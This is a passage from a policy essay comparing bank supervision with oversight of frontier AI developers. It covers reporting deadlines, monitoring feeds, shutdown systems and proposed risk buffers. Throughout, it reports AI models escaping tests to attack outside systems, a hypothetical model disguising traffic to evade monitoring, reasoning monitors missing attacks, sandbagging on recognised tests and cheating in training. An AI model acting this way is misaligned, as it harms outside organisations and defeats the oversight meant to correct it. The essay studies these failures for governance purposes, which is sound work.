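| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours, to the state | The company determines that an incident has occurred |

Every reporting deadline depends on what the company knows, so a company that monitors its models poorly can report later. Even a 24-hour deadline for Anthropic's January incident would not have started until August. The US rule for banks has the same weakness, since they must report a serious computer-security incident within 36 hours of determining that one has occurred. But bank supervisors also have their own examiners and, for large payments, the Federal Reserve's records.

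The definitions matter as much as the deadlines. In California, a "critical safety incident" includes theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model, if either causes death or injury. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines using thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York's amended law largely follows California's approach.

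The Claude incidents probably fall outside this definition, because nobody reported injuries and Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions. The EU's category for cybersecurity breaches fits them better. But the EU's rules mostly apply to models that companies place on the market and largely exclude purely internal tools, according to *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), a proposal for an early warning system for AI.

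The company also decides how to classify an incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes collecting possible incidents from automated monitoring, employees, users, the press and regulators. OpenAI's staff judge each one's severity, investigate it, and analyze whether the law requires a report. This is sensible because someone has to sort serious incidents from trivial ones, and the company knows the most about them. But SVB's managers were also the first to judge their liquidity shortfall, and their supervisors adopted the managers' term for it.

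The US government has no equivalent system. Mehta notes that neither the Commerce Department's export-control bureau nor its center for testing AI models has a mandate to require incident reports or enforce them.

### An invented incident against the deadlines

Suppose an unreleased model escapes from a test one Monday and breaks into a software company that supplies water utilities in Europe and the United States. The model disguises its traffic to evade the developer's monitoring, but not soon enough to prevent a first alert. The developer has signed the EU Code, which covers the incident, and New York's law is in force. The first few hours go as they did for OpenAI on September 20.

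| Time | What happens | Legal deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 a.m. | The model reaches the internet | None |
| 9:15 a.m. | Monitoring raises an alert | None |
| 9:18 a.m. | A staff member acknowledges it | None |
| 9:45 a.m. | The developer's own 30-minute limit passes | None |
| 11:48 a.m. | Someone stops the run by hand | None |
| 3:00 p.m. | Staff read the transcript and find that the model entered the software company and copied records | EU clock starts, with five days to report |
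| Thursday, 3:00 p.m. | The developer decides that the deception makes this a critical safety incident | California and New York clocks start |
| Saturday, 3:00 p.m. | Five days have passed since staff read the transcript | EU report due |
| Sunday, 3:00 p.m. | 72 hours have passed since the developer's decision | New York report due |
| Friday, nearly three weeks after the escape | 15 days have passed since the developer's decision | California report due |

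The first report to a government is due more than five days after the escape. If the developer decided on Thursday that the deception did not materially raise catastrophic risk, it might never have to report the incident to either state.

Now suppose the model also corrupted a software update, and staff realize on Monday afternoon that the update could make drinking water unsafe. California's 24-hour deadline would expire at 3 p.m. on Tuesday, 30 hours after the escape. The EU's two-day deadline would expire on Wednesday if the disruption was serious and irreversible. New York's would expire on Thursday if the developer classified the incident at once. A responsible company would probably tell the authorities much sooner, but the law would allow it to wait while utilities installed the update.

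Requiring a brief first notice, separate from the full report, would help more than shortening the report's deadline, since the developer needs time to work out what happened. For example, regulators could require a developer to notify an official within an hour whenever it fails to resolve a high-severity alert in 30 minutes. The developer would identify the model, say whether the run had stopped and give a contact. In the invented case, the official would have heard by 10:45 a.m. on Monday, an hour before the run ended.

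The main problem is false alarms. A regulator that received dozens of notices a day would soon ignore them, and developers might adjust their monitoring to produce fewer high-severity alerts. An official could check for this by comparing the number of alerts with the amount of testing and occasionally reading alerts that staff had dismissed.

### What officials could watch directly

Instead of waiting for an incident report, a regulator could receive data from a developer continuously, as the Federal Reserve receives daily liquidity reports from the largest banks. Existing rules require much less. California's summaries of internal risk assessments, for example, are normally due every three months.

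| Live data | What it could reveal | What it would miss | Risk of sharing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring alerts | An escape or attempted attack, within minutes | Conduct that fools the monitor, or happens where nobody is monitoring | Transcripts can contain passwords, users' data and working attack methods |
| Computing use | A very large unexplained run, or a sudden multiplication of agents | What a model is doing, and harm done by a single agent | Rivals or investors could infer a company's plans |
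| Internal deployment logs | Which unreleased models are running, with what tools, permissions and safeguards | Connections that the company doesn't know are open | A map of internal systems would help an attacker |
| Evaluation results | Dangerous abilities, before an incident | Behavior that differs outside the test | Details of what a model can do could guide people who want to misuse it |

Alerts would be the most useful of these in an emergency, but the Claude incidents show their limits. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitoring would have caught them. Monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught this kind of behavior, but a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the PyPI attack. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor also concluded that nobody was being harmed. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's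 chief scientist, has said that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

People also overrule alerts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers dismissed some warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Until July, the company generally checked only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the fact, so a regulator would have learned very little from a live feed of that system's alerts.

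Figures on computing use are harder to manipulate, and they might have shown something odd when thousands of OpenAI's agents were active in July. They would have shown almost nothing in the Claude incidents, since each run involved a single copy of the model attacking computers, roughly as the company expected.

Mehta proposes combining several kinds of data in one measure of how much damage a model could do if it misbehaved. He calls it effective compute-at-risk:

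ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective computing power used to train the model. A is the model's autonomy, and R is its reach, or how much of the outside world it can affect. Both A and R are fractions of the highest level seen in the industry. A sealed-off model would otherwise score zero, so he sets a small minimum reach for very capable models.

In an example with invented figures, a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOPs and an autonomy of 0.8 might have a reach of 0.01 in a sealed test, for a score of 8 × 10²⁴. With an open internet connection, its reach might be 0.5 and its score 4 × 10²⁶, or 50 times as high. Anthropic believed that its test environments were sealed, so it would have reported something like the lower figure throughout the incidents, and a regulator relying on that figure would have underestimated the risk while they were happening.

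Data from the network itself would avoid this problem. In its large search, Anthropic looked for simple signs of internet access, such as public addresses in transcripts. A developer could run a similar check continuously on every environment meant to be sealed and send the regulator only the exceptions. These reports would reveal little about the developer's research, and an exception would justify a phone call even if no monitor had judged the model's conduct harmful.

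Officials could use evaluation results from before an incident to decide which models to watch most closely. But models may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Mehta cites research showing that frontier models can deliberately underperform on tests they recognize, which researchers call sandbagging.

Anthropic had a related difficulty when it simulated the PyPI incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so the results can't show whether they would have stopped if the target had been real. In the original incident, Mythos 5 had also described its environment as simulated, despite strong evidence that it was real.

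Outside testers face the same problem, often with less access than the company's own staff. Mehta suggests giving their hours less weight when they have less access. For illustration, he counts an hour with full access to a model as 1 and an hour using only its public interface as 0.2, so 500 hours through the public interface would count as 100. This is a reasonable way to stop a company from presenting shallow testing as thorough, but a model that recognizes tests could still mislead a tester with full access.

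Live data carries serious security and privacy risks. Kahn reports that OpenAI's agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images during the 2026 incidents, and TechSpot describes an internal model that published a researcher's access token for the software site GitHub. Transcripts of such events contain material that a developer should not copy to another organization. Wills's concern that a supervisor's files would attract hackers applies most strongly to these transcripts.

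A regulator could limit these risks by receiving short, standardized alerts and leaving the transcripts on the company's systems, where officials could read them when necessary. The drawback is that the company would control the originals, so it would have to keep them unaltered for a fixed period, and officials would need the right to read them at any hour.

Live monitoring also costs money. OpenAI estimates that its expanded system uses about 20% of its computing capacity, according to The Next Web. But a developer needs most of that monitoring for its own safety, and sending a regulator a short feed of the results would add much less to the cost.

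### Who can stop a model

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes the company's safeguards from training to public release. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the post.

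The stop itself runs through a central system called Control Room. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as able to halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps:

1. Monitoring software reads what a model is writing and doing. Depending on how serious a problem looks, it alerts staff or pauses the job itself.
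2. To pause a job, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped.
3. The next time the job needs the model to produce output, the servers check whether it still has permission, and refuse.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the servers briefly store earlier permissions. If Control Room fails, or someone shuts it down or tampers with it, the servers reject all requests that depend on it. The company loses research time when the system breaks, but this design avoids September's failure, in which a model kept running because the shutdown didn't work.

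The 35 seconds start only when a person or the monitoring software triggers the stop. In September the alert took up to 15 minutes and the manual stop nearly three hours. If Control Room had acted on the alert automatically, the run would have ended within about 16 minutes. If staff had needed to approve the stop, the time they took to decide would have been added to that.

The order to stop a training run at OpenAI comes from the company's staff or software, and no government can issue it. The European Commission can seek a model's withdrawal and the US government can impose export controls, but both powers work through formal demands on a company, and neither lets an official end a training run in the hour when it matters.

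A government could get the power to shut down a developer's AI in two ways. It could connect directly to the developer's shutdown system, but then hackers who broke into the government's computers, or a president who disliked the company, could halt the developer's work. Alternatively, the law could let a named official order the developer to use its own shutdown system, and could require the developer to keep someone on duty who can carry out the order.

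The second arrangement seems much safer, though it would need practice. SVB's transfer of bonds to the Federal Reserve failed partly because the bank had never made the required test transaction. A regulator and a developer could rehearse a halt every few months, on a real job, and record the time between the official's call and the last output.

The official would also need a standard for using the power. Requiring proof that a model is dangerous would bring back the delays of bank supervision. A workable standard might require an unresolved high-severity alert and evidence that the model has reached an outside system. A mistaken halt to training is usually easy to undo, since the developer can resume from a saved copy. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on one model after seeing signs of cheating, and continued from an earlier copy. Halting a released model that hospitals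 or utilities depend on would do more damage, so it should require stronger evidence.

Stopping a model does not undo what it has already done. Ending the PyPI run would not have removed the malicious package from the 15 systems that installed it, and a developer cannot shut down a stolen copy of its model running elsewhere. *Deployment corrections (2023)*, an early proposal for responding to dangerous models after release, advised developers to keep control of access to their models and set up dedicated response teams. A developer that publishes its model's weights permanently gives up most of that control. Responding to an incident therefore also means warning the victims, and the authorities can often reach them faster than an AI company. In July, Anthropic was still trying to contact one of the three organizations a week after it had identified the incidents.

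### When the government heard first

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had first told the US government, then worked with it on what to disclose and when. The government referred to the discoveries in an announcement on December 2. The companies did not publish their methods, and they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

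Officials were better placed here than in any of the summer's incidents, partly because the companies had no reason to be embarrassed by discoveries that showed what their models could do. An escape would be more embarrassing because the company failed to prevent it. The National Security Agency (NSA) was also an obvious agency to tell, since it already advises on cryptography and could tell people to move faster to newer standards that do not share the weaknesses. No federal agency has a comparable duty to receive and respond to a developer's report of an escaped model.

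The example is a limited model for reporting because the companies are withholding the exact dates of discovery. They say they told the government "promptly", but the public cannot tell whether that meant days or months. The companies may have good security reasons for withholding the dates, but a regulator could still require them to record the dates confidentially so that an inspector general could later check how long each step took.

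The government also had time to prepare, because these weaknesses had always existed and the public did not know about them. An escaped model can do its damage in an hour, which is too fast for a careful discussion of what to disclose.

### Sharing New York's reports with other states

Without a federal system, a report may reach one state and not the others. As a partial remedy, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. New York's AI office will be part of its Department of Financial Services, which gives the state a natural connection to such a system.

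He is mainly concerned with internal deployment, where models sometimes run with fewer safeguards than public products. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased research model. To test the model's abilities, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

The proposal's main attraction is that states could adopt it quickly, without waiting for Congress or building a secure system from scratch. An official in a state without an AI law could learn about a weakness that affects that state's agencies. Specialists from several states could read the same report and compare it with earlier ones. States could also notice if a developer had described the same incident differently to different regulators.

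A shared platform would make little difference in the first hours of an incident. New York's 72-hour reporting period starts only when a developer determines that an incident has occurred. The other states that received the report would have no more power to stop the model than New York has. California's reports go to its emergency services office, which might need special access because it is not a financial regulator. Each additional state would also add people who could leak or lose a document describing how a model gets around its controls.

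The platform would be more useful if New York sent short warnings through it as soon as a report arrived, and sent the details later to officials who needed them. A water utility's regulator in another state needs to know that afternoon which supplier's software to stop installing, but not how a model escaped.

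## Where AI developers resemble banks and where they do not

Bank-style oversight of AI makes sense only if AI companies are like banks in the ways that matter to a supervisor. They are in several ways, but bank supervisors also rely on things that AI lacks, such as accounts an examiner can check, capital that absorbs losses, and a government that can calm a panic by promising to pay. The table shows how AI companies compare with banks on each feature and which kind of oversight that favors.

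| Feature of banking | Does AI share it? | What this favors |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders know far more than outsiders | Yes, but AI insiders know less about their own risks | Officials inside the company who can run tests |
| Risk can grow quickly under unchanged rules | Yes, and faster | Frequent reviews |
| Outsiders bear much of the harm | Yes, including people with no link to the company | Public oversight |
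| Competition rewards speed | Yes | Requirements that bind every developer at once |
| A few firms matter most | For now | A permanent team for each firm |
| Penalties change behavior | The company's, but not the model's | Technical controls as well as fines |
| Agreed measures and a long record of failures | No | Judgment over fixed rules |
| Capital absorbs losses | No | Prevention |
| Officials can close a failing firm and contain the damage | Only if nobody else has a copy of the model | Acting before proof |
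| A guarantee can stop a panic | No | Acting before proof |
| Direct losses are financial and limited | Not always | Acting before proof, with limits on the power |

### Where the comparison holds

An AI company's staff know far more about its models than any official does, just as SVB's managers knew more about their bank than its examiners did. The gap is harder to close in AI because the staff don't know everything that matters. An SVB examiner could ask for a list of the bonds the bank owned. But in March 2026, nobody at Anthropic could have told an official about the January break-in, because nobody there knew of it yet. Officials inside an AI company would need to run their own tests and searches as well as ask questions.

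Risk can also build up quickly while the rules stay the same. SVB tripled in size in two years without breaking a capital rule. Mehta estimates that AI capability moves in cycles of weeks to a few quarters, while bank credit cycles last years. A bank's growth appears in its quarterly accounts, but *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early paper on governing frontier models, warns that dangerous AI capabilities can arise unexpectedly. A model can also become more dangerous without further training if its developer connects it to new tools.

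Banks and AI developers can both harm outsiders. People who lose money when a bank fails have mostly dealt with that bank or with another part of the financial system. But the organizations that installed a Claude model's malicious Python package had no such connection to Anthropic's test, and they could not have protected themselves by choosing a more careful developer.

Competition pushes AI companies to take risks, as it does banks. A bank's lenders can charge it more when it looks risky, but Mehta points out that nobody continuously reprices an AI developer's risk in this way. This difference matters less than it seems, because SVB's large depositors could have acted as a similar check but ignored its bond losses until March 2023.

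Only a few firms build the leading AI models, which makes close supervision affordable. Thomas notes that only a handful of models on the market were trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs of compute. But abilities spread beyond the firms that first develop them. In June 2026 Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese company, could reproduce a software attack that had alarmed the US government when Anthropic's newest model produced it. A regulator that supervised only the leading companies would need to add others quickly.

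The comparison weakens when a company wants to obey its regulator but can't. Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann, writing for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) at the London School of Economics, describe this problem at banks that use AI. Supervisors control the bank, but the bank must control its AI, and fines and lost bonuses do not deter an algorithm. An AI developer has the same problem with its main product. SVB's managers could have sold their bonds if a supervisor had ordered it, but a developer whose model has evaded its controls may be unable to carry out an order to stop it.

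### No agreed measures and few failures to study

Bank supervisors agree on how to count capital, though they disagree about how much is enough. A bank's assets equal its liabilities plus its owners' equity, and many entries in its books also appear in someone else's, so an examiner who doubts a loan can check with the borrower. Mehta observes that AI capability has no comparable accounting identity to audit.

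Bank regulators can also use decades of losses to estimate how often each kind of loan goes bad. AI regulators have little evidence besides the incidents of 2026, none of which did catastrophic harm. Those incidents show how a model can get past its controls, but they are little help in estimating how often a model would cause a disaster.

The jailbreak that led the government to restrict Anthropic's models in June shows what this means in practice. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the industry has no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, so governments have no agreed standard for when to act. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, the company began drafting a scale based on four questions:

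- How much more can an attacker do than with tools that already exist?
- For how many different kinds of attack does the technique work?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack?
- How easily can someone find or obtain the technique?

These are sensible questions, and the first is the most useful, because a jailbreak matters little if it unlocks something any older model will do. But Anthropic had not yet said how the four scores would combine. The companies whose models would be scored are also drafting the scale, whereas bank regulators set the standard risk weights.

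A regulator without good measures has to rely more on judgment than on fixed rules. It will need an even firmer duty to decide than SVB's examiners did, because they hesitated even with numbers to go on.

### Carrying bank buffers over to AI

Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* is the most developed attempt to use bank tools on frontier AI. It is based on Basel III, the international bank rules that regulators wrote after the 2008 crisis. Some of those rules are macroprudential, meaning they deal with risk building up across many banks at once. Mehta thinks AI oversight has concentrated on one model or release at a time and would miss a danger shared by several companies. He applies his system to models that developers use internally, because those are often the most capable and the least regulated.

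The system's first part is a reporting pipeline. Company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would use a standard format to report dangerous abilities, signs of lost control, security breaches such as stolen weights, and failures of a model's training to make it behave as intended. A government coordinator would sort the reports by severity and pass each one to the working group for that type of threat. Each group would have agreed in advance how to respond, such as by cutting a model's network connection, and would take the worst cases to the National Security Council.

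The coordinator would also look for patterns that no single company can see. For example, a warning would go out if the same kind of jailbreak worked at two companies within one reporting period, or if several companies crossed a danger threshold at about the same time.

This part of the proposal is the most likely to work because it doesn't depend on a precise measure of danger. Naming a group that must respond also makes it less likely that a warning will be ignored, as the one about SVB's bond losses was. But the pipeline starts only when someone notices a problem and reports it. Mehta proposes a voluntary pilot because no US agency can currently require the reports.

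The second part is a set of safety buffers. Riskier models would need stronger safeguards, just as banks must hold more capital against riskier assets. Three measures determine how strong the safeguards must be. The first is effective compute-at-risk, his product of compute, autonomy and reach. The second is his weighted count of testing hours, which gives less credit to testers who are less independent or have less access. The third is a score from 0 to 1 for how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

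Mehta's hypothetical Model X took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, and about 400 researchers use it inside one company. Its autonomy is 0.70, and its reach is 0.15 because it can write to a system that feeds the company's products.

3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵

That falls below 5 × 10²⁵, where his strictest tier begins. But the company has disclosed only part of what tools the model can use, so its autonomy might be as high as 0.85, and its reach might be as high as 0.25. Mehta uses the upper figures:

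3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 6.4 × 10²⁵

Model X therefore lands in the strictest tier. A company that hides information gets a higher score, which is a good incentive.

The incentive is weaker in this example than Mehta suggests, though. He attributes Model X's place in the top tier to partial disclosure. But even if the company fully disclosed the model's tools and confirmed the 0.70, the uncertainty about reach would still give 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.25 = 5.25 × 10²⁵, which is above the top-tier threshold. Disclosing the tools would not move the model to a lower tier unless the company also resolved the uncertainty about reach.

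The hours of testing work out as follows.

| Tester | Hours | Credit for independence | Credit for access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own team, with full access | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| A contracted outside team that can retrain the model | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A national AI safety institute, using a programming interface | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

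Mehta's illustrative minimum for the top tier is 1,000 hours, so Model X is 412 hours short. It also scores 0.62 for consistency, below the minimum of 0.75, because it refuses harmful requests reliably in short tests but less reliably during long tasks. The company would have to restrict the model's network access, suspend the model's write access to the product system until an independent audit, stop adding users or tools, and accept more outside testing.

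The table also shows how a company could game the minimum. Its own team's hours count for 0.3 each, so it could cover the gap with another 1,373 of them, about a month's work for nine people, without any outsider seeing the model again. A safety institute with full access could cover the same gap in 412 hours. Mehta would discount hours spent repeating old tests, and the mandatory outside evaluation would still apply, but a separate minimum for independent hours would be simpler and harder to get around.

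### Buffers that tighten as shared risk builds

Basel III lets regulators require more capital when credit across the economy is growing unusually fast. Mehta wants AI safeguards to tighten in the same way when capability surges across the industry. The trigger would be a public index based mainly on how quickly the leading companies' compute-at-risk scores are rising, and partly on benchmark results and the number of models crossing danger thresholds.

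The coordinator would have to respond to the index in public and give reasons, but would be free to decide whether to change the safeguards. This is close to the forced reviews that might have helped at SVB, and it suits a field where any single number is likely to be wrong. If one model crossed a danger threshold, the coordinator could tighten controls at once without waiting for the index to change.

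The index has a flaw that Mehta doesn't discuss. He measures autonomy and reach against the most autonomous and widely used models in the industry. If every company's models became twice as autonomous next year, their autonomy scores would stay the same, and the main part of the index would not move unless training compute also rose. If only one company's model did, its rivals' scores would fall. Model X's autonomy score would drop from 0.70 to 0.35 and its compute-at-risk would halve, although the model itself had not changed. The benchmark results might reflect an industry-wide surge, but the index would then rely mostly on them to detect it. Measuring against a fixed reference model would avoid the problem.

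Mehta proposes a program of exercises as the AI counterpart to bank stress tests, in which regulators invent a severe recession, estimate a bank's losses and check whether it would have enough capital left. The exercises would simulate events such as an insider stealing a company's internal AI agent, or an attacker tampering with the software used in training. Organizers would measure how long the attack went undetected and whether the agreed response worked.

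These exercises would test something useful, since slow detection and a failed shutdown caused much of the trouble in 2026. But a bank stress test estimates a loss in dollars that regulators can compare with the bank's capital. An AI exercise can show that a company took six hours to respond, but nobody knows how many hours are too many for a given model.

Mehta's proposal has not been tried. His thresholds are illustrative, and his paper reports no experiments. He assumes that major developers would comply and that governments would want the system, and he admits that the US agency he has in mind is currently disinclined to enforce it. He also raises the objection that ratios and tiers could give a false appearance of rigor, and responds by treating the measures as something to calibrate and try to disprove. That is reasonable for a pilot, but a regulator would be unwise to rely on the scores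 until that work is done.

### What a buffer cannot absorb

The function of bank capital doesn't transfer to AI developers, although Mehta says he is transferring the function of bank tools and not their form. If a bank with $10 billion of capital loses $4 billion, its owners take the loss and its depositors are safe. Mehta's buffers are extra testing, isolation and audits, which make an accident less likely. Testing doesn't absorb any of the harm once a model's weights have leaked or the model has given someone a workable weapon design.

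A developer's own money is a poor substitute. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a recent funding round valued Anthropic at $965 billion, which could pay for a lot of compensation. But a company's value would probably collapse after it caused a disaster, just when victims needed the money, and payment can't reverse an epidemic.

The defenses that can absorb some of the harm from AI are mostly outside the AI companies. Hospitals can keep backups, software makers can fix flaws, and governments can stockpile medicines. This makes staggered release more valuable. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to selected cybersecurity defenders, which gave them time to repair their systems before attackers got similar tools. A regulator could check whether outside defenses are ready before it allows a wider release. The approach works best for cyberattacks, because a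 software fix can be permanent, and less well for biological weapons, because defenses take much longer to build.

Bank losses are less bounded than this comparison implies. A bank's creditors can't lose more than the bank owes them, but the 2008 crisis did damage far beyond any bank's balance sheet. The difference is that governments can replace lost money and support a weak economy, even if they do it badly, but they cannot bring back people killed by a new pathogen.

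### Closing a bank and recalling a model

California's regulators closed SVB on a Friday, and by Sunday federal officials had promised to protect all of its depositors. The closest parallel in AI began on Friday, June 12, 2026, when Anthropic received an order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone that night.

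The order was as fast as a bank closure, but it did nothing to protect customers. When the FDIC takes over and shuts a bank, it also looks after the insured depositors. Fable's users lost access for 19 days, although Anthropic's older models stayed available. A hospital or bank that relied on the model would have had to find its own replacement. Large banks have to write "living wills", plans for their own orderly closure, and Mehta suggests that AI companies write similar plans for shutting down or retiring a model. Writing such a plan would at least reveal who depends on the model.

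The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced in July, would create a more regular shutdown power. It would require developers to be able to stop their most powerful systems, and it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, officials could act after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. A company that defied an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day.

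The bill would not have covered the incident that inspired it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it excludes events during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face began in a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill also applies only if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, which, read literally, would exclude a model in its first months on sale. The cybersecurity agency that would write the detailed rules might be able to close some of these gaps, since it would decide which companies, models and incidents are covered, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In late November the bill was still in committee.

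Even a perfect switch would not work on a stolen copy of a model, and whoever holds the copy can remove its safeguards. When officials close a bank, they take over its accounts and assets, and nobody can run a copy of the bank elsewhere. *Frontier AI Regulation* lists the difficulty of stopping capabilities from spreading as one of the main reasons that frontier models are hard to regulate. Thomas would require US companies that host freely downloadable models to offer only versions that have passed safety tests and to attest that they have not weakened them. This would cover most business use, but Thomas concedes that no blocking will stop a determined user of a foreign model.

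AI also has no equivalent of the deposit guarantee. If the government credibly promises to pay everyone, depositors have no reason to run, and the promise may cost little if the bank is sound. The promise does not always work at once. In 2023, the runs on other banks lasted another day after officials announced their rescue. But no official announcement would make an escaped model less dangerous, because the danger does not come from a fear that officials could remove.

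Authorities may have less time to respond to future bank crises. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI systems that manage banks' money to shorten crises to minutes or hours, too fast for committees, and they suggest that authorities set up facilities that release cash automatically. The nearest equivalent at an AI company is an automatic shutdown, though it only prevents further harm, while emergency cash can save the bank.

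A bank supervisor who acts openly can start the run she is trying to prevent, but ordering a developer to pause a model doesn't make the model more dangerous. This difference makes an AI regulator's job easier, because she has less reason to keep her concerns quiet, except where publishing the details would help attackers.

### How much proof to require

The lack of measures and the irreversible nature of some harms pull in different directions. Without good measures, officials can't write precise rules and will often be wrong. If some harms are permanent, officials who wait for certainty will be too late. A simple calculation shows how much the second point matters. Suppose a model has a probability p of causing damage D, and halting it now costs C. If officials wait for proof, they can still prevent or repair a share s of the damage. Halting the model now is worthwhile if:

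p × D × (1 − s) > C

Suppose a halt costs $100 million and the damage would be $10 billion. If officials could still fix 90% of the damage later, a halt is worthwhile only if the probability of the damage is above 10%. If they could fix none of it, because someone would already have copied the weights, a probability above 1% is enough. The share of damage they could fix can also shrink while they wait, as it did at SVB once interest rates rose.

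Nuclear regulation handles irreversible harm better than bank supervision does. A US nuclear plant needs a license before it can operate, its owner must make the case that it is safe, and the regulator bases inspectors at the site. This approach suits irreversible decisions such as releasing a model's weights. But reactors change slowly and engineers can estimate how often a core is likely to be damaged, whereas AI developers update their models constantly and have no comparable estimate. Aviation is a better example for learning from accidents, because investigators publish what went wrong and every airline can act on it. Aviation regulators can also ground every aircraft of a faulty design, but AI regulators could not do the same with copied weights. Bank supervision is still the closer model for routine oversight of a company whose product keeps changing.

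The first objection to strong powers is that nobody can measure p for AI. And if D has no limit, the formula can justify halting almost anything. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of $10 trillion in damage is an expected loss of $1 billion, ten times the cost of that $100 million halt. Even Wills, who supports supervision, calls many of the most serious risks speculative. ActuIA, a French AI news outlet, writes of the June case that if a model's ability to read code and suggest fixes is enough to ban it, the ban could soon cover every frontier model. But it also warns that governments will act too late if they demand too much proof.

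The June order supports the critics' case. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic later found that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. In the formula, D should include only the damage that a halt would prevent. If attackers could get the same help elsewhere, that damage was close to zero, and the order failed even a very low standard of proof.

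Anthropic ran these tests itself and cites them in its own defense, and the government has not published its reasoning. But the company also says federal researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. Kahn quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who was less sympathetic and argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

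Officials can also use strong powers for political ends. Kahn reports that some people saw the order as another attempt to punish Anthropic, which had been fighting the Pentagon over limits on the military use of its models. Mehta lists this kind of abuse among his system's possible failures and suggests court review, powers that expire unless Congress renews them, and legal limits on how officials use companies' data. These remedies matter more in AI than in banking because officials can more easily claim that a danger exists when they can't measure it.

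The two concerns are easier to reconcile if longer orders require stronger evidence. Officials could halt a model for a few days on limited evidence, but they would have to show the company that evidence and justify any extension to an independent reviewer. This would come close to what Anthropic says it wants, a power to block unsafe releases under a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". But technical disputes take time. Anthropic and the government needed 18 days to settle theirs, so officials limited to a few days would often ask for more, and the reviewer would need enough expertise to judge whether the danger was real or the officials were being too cautious.
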